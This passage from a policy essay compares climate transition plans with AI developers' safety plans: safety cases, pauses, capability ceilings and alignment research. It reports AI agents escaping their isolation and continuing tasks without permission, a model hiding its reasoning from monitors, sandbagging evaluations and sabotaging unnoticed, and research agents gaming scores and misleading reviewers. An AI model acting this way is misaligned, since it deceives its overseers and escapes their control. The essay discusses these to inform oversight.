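| Coal mine | Coal for burning | Carbon dioxide from its customers' chimneys | The mining, or at least the sale of coal for burning |
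| Steelmaker | Steel | Carbon dioxide from its furnaces | Nearly all the emissions |
| AI developer | Access to its models | A chance of catastrophe | Any risk above an acceptable level |

The critic's contrast comes largely from describing the climate plan by its by-product, which ends, and the AI plan by its activity, which continues. But steelmaking continues under a climate plan, just as AI development continues under an AI plan. Emissions end, and if the AI plan succeeds, so does the unacceptable part of the risk. Even the mine's owner could stay in business as an energy company by building wind farms.

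But describing a coal mine's business differently doesn't let it carry on without the harm. Customers buy coal to burn its carbon, and the reaction that gives them heat also produces the carbon dioxide that does the damage. A steelmaker can use hydrogen instead of coal to remove the oxygen from iron ore, and its customers still get the steel they want. AI developers are more like the steelmaker as long as they can remove the danger and keep the ability that their customers pay for.

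### Whether developers can separate danger from capability

Misalignment looks most like the steelmaker's carbon emissions, since few customers want a model that deceives them. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and tended to continue with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company evidently thinks it can change the model's behaviour and keep its ability, but that doesn't show it has a reliable method for doing so.

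Preventing misuse is more like cutting coal use, because reducing the harm also means selling less of what customers want. The skill that lets a model find a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank's engineers and a thief. A developer can restrict who uses the skill, but this will also block some honest customers. Suppose a model receives 1 million requests about software security, of which 1,000 come from criminals. A filter that stops 95% of the criminal requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others would let 50 criminal requests through and refuse about 20,000 honest ones. A stricter filter would stop more criminal requests but also refuse more honest ones.

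At high enough levels, an AI's capability may itself be the danger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. It also reports that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A steelmaker that doubles its output of hydrogen-made steel still emits very little, but a developer that doubles the capability of its models may increase the danger and lose some of its means of containing it.

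The last point is a conjecture, because no such superintelligence exists, and it comes from a company that wants to keep building more capable AI. If it is right, an AI developer now resembles the steelmaker but could later resemble the mine.

### The safety case

Governments already use safety cases to regulate dangerous activities that they want to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written them for decades.

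In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the next shift started the pump without knowing this. Britain kept producing oil, but after a public inquiry it passed rules in 1992 that required each offshore installation to have a safety case. The operator had to identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controlled each danger, and get the regulator to accept the case before it could operate.

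British safety law also gives regulators a test for which risks are acceptable. A firm must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means it can refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that no worker should normally have to tolerate a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000. Suppose a new alarm would cut each worker's yearly chance of death from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 at a site with 100 workers. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.2 deaths on average. The firm would have to install the alarm if it cost £200,000, but not if it cost £500 million.

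A safety framework describes how a developer will treat its models in general, while a safety case makes a claim about one system in one setting. For example, a developer might claim that a particular training run will not let the model escape onto the internet. It could support this with evidence that the model rarely tries to escape, that the sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs) would contain it if it did, and that monitors would notice in time if the sandbox failed. A reviewer could then attack each part. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such an attack, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its research systems.

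Developers would need such arguments well before they sold anything. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a model can escape or be stolen while still in development. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

OpenAI accepted much of this in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour.

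OpenAI's guidelines say developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, track whether models recognise tests, and keep unalterable records of what agents do, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time.

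The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. But the company reviews its own argument at every stage, whereas on an oil platform the regulator has the veto. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the company's decision. A chief scientist who blocks a training run may be blocking a project the company's income depends on.

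Outside acceptance of a safety case isn't enough either if the case is a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger, and the official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Kierans and colleagues cite a similar failure in Japan, where the nuclear industry's governance before the Fukushima accident encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while complying with formal procedures. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety staff in 2026, thinks AI laboratories work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

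A plan law could still borrow the acceptance step. The framework would specify when a safety case is due and what it has to prove, and the developer could not proceed until somebody outside the company had accepted it. If 15 developers each took two models a year through three stages, the regulator would have 90 cases to read each year. That is a lot of work for a small office, but possible for a well-funded one.

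### Kaminski's objection

A safety case is used to judge whether a system is safe enough to use, but not whether anybody should use it. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, Kaminski argues that this is common in risk regulation, which tends to fix a technology so that people can use it and seldom considers whether it might be better not to use it at all. She calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Risk regulation can also present policy decisions as technical ones.

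A regulator might require the developer of a program that rejects job applicants to test it for bias and report how often it makes mistakes. An applicant may still object to having a machine reject her at all, however rarely it makes mistakes. Similarly, a safety case could show that monitors would catch 99% of the dangerous actions of an AI that replaces its developer's entire research staff, but it would not show whether the public wants such an AI to exist.

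A regulator can in effect ban a system that is too dangerous by refusing to accept its safety case. It couldn't stop a safe but unwelcome system this way, because the developer could make a good safety case for it.

Article 22 did slightly better here because it required companies to address their exposure to coal, oil and gas where relevant. But it let each company decide what to do about that exposure, and a coal mining company is unlikely to decide to close its mines. Germany passed a law in 2020 that set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power. Once such a date exists, company plans are useful for working out which plants close first and what happens to the workers. An AI plan law could similarly require developers to list the systems they will not build, but a legislature that wants to rule out a type of AI should do so itself.

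### The case for stopping

Some people think legislators should prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The concerns it listed included the loss of people's economic role, freedom, dignity and control, risks to national security, and possible human extinction.

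These concerns support a better argument than the critic's. If a superintelligence is dangerous because of what it can do, then its developer, like a coal mine, makes a dangerous product, and safeguards on the production process will not remove the danger. Regulators also cannot count on learning from the first disaster. Britain wrote its offshore rules after 167 people had died, but after an irreversible loss of control there might be nobody able to write rules. A safety case also needs evidence, but the only models available for testing are weaker than the one in question, and their good behaviour may not carry over to it.

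On this view, a strict regulator would have to reject any safety case for superintelligence today, so for now requiring a safety case has the same result as the prohibition. A good enough safety case would satisfy the regulator, but lifting the statement's prohibition would also require public support, which partly answers Kaminski's objection.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Amodei also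 doesn't make clear whether he would welcome a pause that included every country.

That omission matters because the argument about rivals applies only to a partial stop. Suppose a careful developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe by building superintelligence soon, and its rival a 20% risk. If only the careful developer stops, the rival builds it and the risk is 20%. If both stop and ten years of research bring the risk down to 2%, the world has avoided most of the danger, but it has gone ten years without the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so on his view a long delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented.

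Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. He would have companies resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as they could without falling behind.

History gives some reason to doubt that such negotiations would succeed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to the same work, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was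 more successful once both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Hatz also notes a common criticism of the analogy, that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses across the economy. A ban on superintelligence would be narrower than a ban on AI, since developers could still sell less capable models, but it would have to define which models count as superintelligence. The closest climate equivalent is refusing to license new coal mines. This costs less than closing working mines, though companies that have already bought land for new ones would probably object.

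### Pacing and pausing

Most of the slowdowns that AI companies proposed or carried out in 2026 were much milder than a stop. They were usually called pacing, as in the titles of a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and of Amodei's September essay. Pacing means slowing the growth of models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei expected progress to still seem fast. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

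Lifland disagrees mostly about that figure. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Pacing at home may be enough if the research takes a year or two, but if it takes twenty, pacing at home only postpones the danger slightly.

In the second part of his essay, on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for laws that would enforce a slower pace. One measure targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which the new model may work only on safety and security research.

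Such a wait limits a fast developer more than a slow one. If a developer needs 120 days for each new generation, a 90-day wait could stretch this to as much as 210 days, reducing its output over two years from six generations to three or four. If AI later cut the work to 30 days, the same wait could stretch the cycle to up to 120 days, reducing output over two years from 24 generations to six. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

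The companies also temporarily stopped some work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe which work stopped and which continued.

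| Start, in 2026 | What the company halted or delayed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent got round its internet restrictions | Safety and security work |
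| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training for its next model, by at least six weeks, until January 2027 | Smaller-scale research |

These pauses did not mean the companies were giving up AI development, just as a steelmaker that shuts a furnace for two weeks to repair it is not giving up steel. Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* mentions that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed training their successor.

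The pauses show that a developer can halt expensive work at short notice, which weakens the claim that any pause is infeasible. They provide much less evidence about pauses that last years or that a company did not choose. OpenAI complains that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, which leaves the company free to drop them.

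A law mandating corporate plans could make such pauses less dependent on goodwill by requiring each plan to state what triggers a pause, which work the pause covers, and who decides whether that work may resume. OpenAI already has a rule that could serve as a model. Help Net Security reports that the company expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a probable breach of a critical security boundary is a false alarm.

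### End states an AI plan could name

Nobody could check a numerical limit on risk, so a plan could set a limit on capability instead. OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Its chief executive says these limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Amodei would let a government agency block models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

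Neither has said where the first limit should be. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI also doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limit. OpenAI wants to measure ability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A limit set in perplexity would therefore be much easier to dispute than an emissions limit set in tonnes.

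A ceiling can also be a condition on a particular activity. OpenAI wrote in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. An inspector could more easily check whether people still decide what goes into the next model than whether the model exceeds a limit on intelligence. But as AI does more of the research, people will argue about how much a person has to do for the process to count as human-led.

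The end state of an AI plan could combine a ceiling with a standard for everything below it. A developer might commit itself to reaching this position by 2028:

- it starts no frontier training run, internal use or release until an outside regulator has accepted the safety case;
- it builds no system above a ceiling set by law, and the ceiling rises only when the legislature's stated conditions on safety and public consent have been met;
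- it can withdraw any model within a day.

A developer could reach this state and then maintain it, as a steelmaker maintains net zero. The ceiling also accommodates people who want superintelligence stopped, because a legislature that agrees with them can set it just below superintelligence and keep it there.

A developer would need money and preparation to keep the commitment to withdraw a model. Some governments make mining companies set aside funds for closure before they start digging, so that a company can't avoid the cost by going bankrupt. Governments could similarly require an AI developer to keep an older, safer model ready to take over its customers' work. If 10,000 hospitals and banks rely on the newest model and have no replacement, a regulator will hesitate to order its withdrawal even when the safety case has failed.

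## Known ways to cut emissions and the unsolved problem of alignment

Article 22 required a company to name its decarbonisation levers and the funding for them. A cement maker can do this because engineers know many ways to cut its emissions, and roughly what each costs. An AI developer can list precautions too, but nobody knows which of them, if any, would keep a much more capable model doing what people want. A critic could conclude that the law can't sensibly require a company to schedule and fund a method that doesn't exist yet.

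### What an abatement cost curve tells a regulator

A marginal abatement cost curve ranks measures for cutting emissions from the cheapest per tonne to the most expensive, and shows how much each would cut. The hypothetical cement maker that emits 2 million tonnes a year might have four such measures. Their costs include equipment, spread over its working life, with any savings subtracted. Clinker is the burnt limestone product that makes up most of ordinary cement.

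| Measure | Yearly cut in tonnes | Cost per tonne | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace some of the clinker with heated clay | 200,000 | −€10 | −€2 million |
| Modernise the kilns so that they need less fuel | 150,000 | €20 | €3 million |
| Burn waste wood instead of coal | 250,000 | €50 | €12.5 million |
| Capture the carbon dioxide that remains | 1,200,000 | €120 | €144 million |

The first three measures cut emissions by 600,000 tonnes for €13.5 million a year, which is enough to meet the 2030 target of 1.4 million tonnes. To meet its 2040 target of 0.6 million tonnes, the company also has to capture 800,000 tonnes, for a further €96 million a year.

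A regulator who has the curve can find faults in a plan without knowing how to run a kiln. If the company promises to cut 1.4 million tonnes by 2030 but its plan includes only the clay and the kilns, the plan is 250,000 tonnes short. If the company sets aside €5 million a year, it can't pay for the wood. If it claims that it can't afford any cuts, the regulator can reply that the first three measures cost less per tonne than a carbon price of €80. The regulator can also check the company's figures against those of other cement makers.

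The curve is less exact than it looks, because the measures affect one another. The capture equipment in the example removes about 86% of the carbon dioxide that reaches it. Used alone, it would remove about 1.7 million tonnes, so a company that added up cuts calculated separately would claim to cut 2.3 million tonnes when it emits only 2 million. Measures that seem to save money also deserve suspicion. If clay is cheaper than clinker, the company should explain why it doesn't use clay already. Perhaps builders don't trust the new cement, and the table omits what that distrust would cost the company.

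In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut global greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 by at least half of their 2019 level. More than half of this potential came from measures costing under $20 a tonne. The 2019 level was about 59 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so half is roughly 30 billion. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme put the potential at up to 31 billion tonnes for 2030 and 41 billion for 2035, but it included measures costing up to $200 a tonne. Both are estimates of what is possible, and the world is doing much less.

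The known measures are not enough to reach net zero. In 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published a path to net zero by 2050 in which almost half of the cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstration projects. In its 2023 update the share was about 35%, because some of those technologies had reached the market. So a company that writes a climate plan today can rely on existing equipment for most of the next decade's cuts, but part of its plan for 2050 depends on technologies that may never reach the market.

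### Safeguards that developers already have

Some AI safeguards are concrete measures, comparable to installing a new kiln to cut emissions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, lists its safeguards for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, and special access for trusted users whose work the classifiers would otherwise block. The company also pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round the safeguards, and uses security controls to stop thieves from copying the model weights.

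People can test these measures by attacking them. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it built an automated system to look for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. The company compared the system with the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks, using eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had taken weeks to months. Better attacks let the company repair weaknesses sooner, though criminals may eventually have similar tools.

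Security also has recognised levels. The think tank RAND defines five, and the fourth should withstand most operations by the most capable government hackers. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt roughly that level for models that could give well-resourced teams expert-level help with new weapons, but it doesn't promise to reach it alone.

None of this gives a cost per unit of risk, because nobody can measure the risk in units, and Anthropic says it can't assure any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. But a regulator could still use the list much as it would use the cement maker's, by asking what each developer's classifier for biological weapons costs and how long it withstood the last round of attacks.

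### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

Developers also have ways to improve alignment, some of which work on current models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, reports that Astra kept to its authorised tasks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks of the kind OpenAI's staff give to its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the choice of data to the way it grades the model's attempts.

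The same overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor. Models like Astra reason in writing before they act, and OpenAI's monitors read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the decline in its ability to monitor the model serious.

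Together, these two findings make a drop in flags hard to interpret. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 1,000 tasks and the monitors catch 90% of the cases, producing 900 flags. If the next model gets 450 flags, it may have misbehaved in 500 tasks with the monitors still catching 90%, or in 1,000 tasks with the monitors catching only 45%. OpenAI has some evidence for the first explanation. Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers instructed it to, and it seems unable to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. But the company concludes that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

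Progress on aligning one model may not carry over to the next, so alignment has to be demonstrated again for each new model, often with new tests. Within weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over problems with its alignment. To its credit, the company found the problems in testing before the public release. By contrast, a cement maker that has converted a kiln from coal to wood doesn't have to worry that the kiln will go back to coal undetected when it installs a larger one.

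The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts with the backing of more than 30 governments and published in February, found that safeguards were improving but that none was reliable alone. It recommended using several in layers, and warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Layering helps if the safeguards fail independently, but it doesn't provide assurance about systems more capable than any yet tested, and no developer claims to have a method that does.

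### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from a study in which AI did the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored).

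Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

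A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40% to 70%, for instance, closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another scores 60% overall, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

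| Failure | Share of the gap that the best method closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that the source doesn't support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For every failure, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

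The cost was low. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety were paid $150 an hour and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures that they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes their result look better. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

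This is the closest anyone has come to an abatement cost curve for alignment, since it measures how much several methods achieve and what it costs to find them. But it has large gaps. The check for whether training had damaged the models' other abilities could miss a drop of about 10 points, and their instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers produce their strongest agents.

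Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or choose only favourable runs.

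The study also included a test closer to the real problem, in which a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, corrected an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some relevant training, and the score covers only the same ten failures.

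All ten failures were known and had tests before the agents started. The agents need a score to improve, so the method doesn't help with failures that first appear in more capable models or that show up only after days of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes an earlier study, treats the alignment of models smarter than people as a separate research area, called scalable oversight. People may not be able to judge whether such a model's answer is good, in which case they can't write the benchmark. On a curve like the one for cement, the left side is starting to fill in, but the right side, where the large and difficult cuts should be, is mostly blank.

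### Whether the main obstacle is will

Some people think the shortage of methods is exaggerated. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that both are mainly policy problems, and that political will is scarcer than technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Five years ago he thought solving misalignment would take a brilliant new insight, but he now thinks that "a list of 40 things", none of which seems that hard, would probably remove most of the problem.

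A simple calculation shows why this could be right. If each of the 40 measures removed a tenth of the risk that the others leave, all 40 together would reduce the risk to 1.5% of its original level, and 20 would reduce it to 12%. A developer that stopped halfway because of the cost would be running about eight times the risk it needed to, even though the remaining measures already exist. If most developers are in this position, a plan mandate suits the problem well, because it can oblige them to do what they already know how to do.

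The July breach of Hugging Face partly supports this view. OpenAI's agents got round their isolation, and OpenAI afterwards tightened its isolation, network controls and monitoring, which are engineering measures it could have taken earlier.

But the calculation assumes that the measures fail independently, and many of them probably depend on people or other models noticing what a model is doing. If a model can evade one monitor that reads its reasoning, it may evade several, and those monitors would then no longer remove a tenth each. Astra's results suggest that this could become a problem. Shlegeris also says only that the measures would "probably" leave little of the problem, and the estimate appears to concern systems like those we can foresee. Dahlgren herself thinks the most striking difference from climate change is that people understand the effects of very advanced AI less well.

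The larger obstacle to aligning today's models is probably that companies lack the will to use known measures, while for far more capable models it is probably that adequate methods don't exist yet. A law requiring corporate plans should therefore be strict about the known measures and shouldn't accept the unsolved research problem as an excuse for neglecting them.

### Cement, aviation and carbon removal

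A defender of the climate model could reply that climate plans also depend on unproven technology. More than half of a typical cement plant's emissions come from the limestone itself, so a plant that keeps using limestone can't get near zero without capturing carbon. The first cement plant to capture carbon on an industrial scale, at Brevik in Norway, opened in 2025. It is designed to capture 400,000 tonnes a year, about half of its emissions. Batteries are too heavy for long flights, so airlines need fuel made from waste, plants or captured carbon. Such fuel made up less than 1% of what they burned in 2025.

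Carbon removal is further behind. Researchers estimated in 2024 that people remove about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests. Newer methods, such as machines that filter it from the air, removed about 1.3 million tonnes, slightly less than the cement maker's emissions in 2030.

The reply is right that climate plans can include unproven measures. Article 22 told companies to include new technologies where appropriate. But "unproven" means something different for carbon capture than for alignment. Engineers know the chemistry of carbon capture and can measure how much carbon dioxide a plant captures. The doubts are about cost, pipelines, storage sites and whether companies can build enough plants. With alignment, researchers don't know which method would work on a far more capable model, and if they tried one, they might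 not be able to tell whether it had worked.

The consequences of failure also differ. Suppose the cement maker's capture equipment doesn't work in 2040. The company emits 800,000 tonnes a year more than planned, or 4 million over five years, which adds about 0.0000018 °C to global warming. Its meters show the failure in the first month. The company can buy emission permits, cut production, or pay another company to make the cuts, and it can try again with better equipment.

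Suppose a developer starts training a much more capable model in 2027 because it expects to have a reliable test for hidden deception by 2028. If the test doesn't arrive, the developer can still decide not to use the model. If a test arrives but doesn't work, the developer may believe the model is safe and give it control of the developer's research. The developer would then have no measurement to reveal the mistake, and may be unable to undo the damage. The cement maker can make up for a failed plan afterwards, but the developer may need a working test before it takes the next step.

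Even the milder climate version of this bet has strong critics. In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters objected that many models kept warming below 2 °C only by assuming that people would later remove carbon dioxide on a huge scale, which they called "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If the removal fails, most of the people living with the extra warming will not be the ones who emitted the carbon. In 2020 Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced the same pattern back to 1992. They found that politicians had repeatedly met new climate targets with promises of new technology, which made it easier to put off cuts. This reading of the history is plausible, but the effect hasn't been measured, because nobody can say how much faster emissions would have fallen without the promises.

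The cement maker could cut 10 million tonnes of emissions over the next decade, or emit them and promise to remove 10 million tonnes in the 2050s. Both plans have the same net emissions on paper. By the 2050s, the people who wrote the second plan will have retired. If the removal machines then deliver only a tenth of what the company expected, 9 million tonnes will stay in the air.

Developers can make a similar promise when they say that future AI will solve alignment. The August study gives this promise some support, and more capable models may be better researchers. But a developer that relies on the promise has to build the more capable model before it has a method for making that model safe, and has to trust the model's work on its own successors. The promise also makes it easier for developers to avoid restraint now.

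Climate researchers have proposed setting separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a company can't promise removals instead of making cuts. A law requiring plans from AI developers could apply the same principle. A developer could describe the research it expects to succeed, but it couldn't use the expected results to justify weaker precautions today.

### Promising effort and promising milestones

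A company can commit to doing alignment research even though it can't guarantee the results. Such a commitment is easiest to check if it specifies a share of resources. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence, over four years. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. A legal duty to keep the pledge might have helped, since an inspector could have checked the computing logs against it.

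But the law would need to define what counts as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse rude requests is safety work in a sense, and a developer could reach 20% with research it would have done anyway to please customers. Spending is also a poor measure of results, since the cement maker could spend €96 million on capture equipment that doesn't work.

Public milestones are more informative, and Anthropic has tried them. Since February 2026 its policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company describes these as public goals on which it will openly grade itself, rather than "hard commitments". It publishes each change with a reason, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the original wording, dates and stated confidence, so outsiders can compare the goals with the results.

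| Goal | Target date | What had happened by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the paid outsiders do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved early |
| First phase of a prototype for extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, by the company's account, but without matching physical controls |
| Check training data, audit models' alignment, and test the audits | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
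| Record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats | 1 January 2027 | Still open |

The alignment goal fared worst. Anthropic had promised to review a sample of its training data for conflicts with the document that describes how its models should behave. It ran the review, found nothing its other checks had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It had also promised to test its audits thoroughly on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and concedes it did this less than intended. But it kept the document up to date and made research into the models' inner workings an important part of its assessments. It has since retired the goal while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment.

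On that date the roadmap had goals with target dates for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment, even though the company considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Leaving out alignment goals was honest and probably better than setting a meaningless target. It also fits the critic's argument, since even a developer that wants to set alignment milestones has had trouble finding any worth keeping.

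The retired goal described procedures and mentioned a result only as a longer-term hope, that serious violations in real use would become rare. Anthropic could have met every part of it with a badly misaligned model, as long as it carried out the audits. A better milestone would test whether a method works. For example, one team could secretly train 20 models, ten of them with a hidden goal, and give another team a month to identify those ten. Success would not prove that the method works on a model that developed its own hidden goal, but failure would be unambiguous.

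A law could strengthen such roadmaps without dictating their goals. It could require a developer to replace a retired goal within, say, 60 days, to have an outsider grade its progress, and to state in advance what result would count as failure. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether it followed its main procedures.

### Promising to stop

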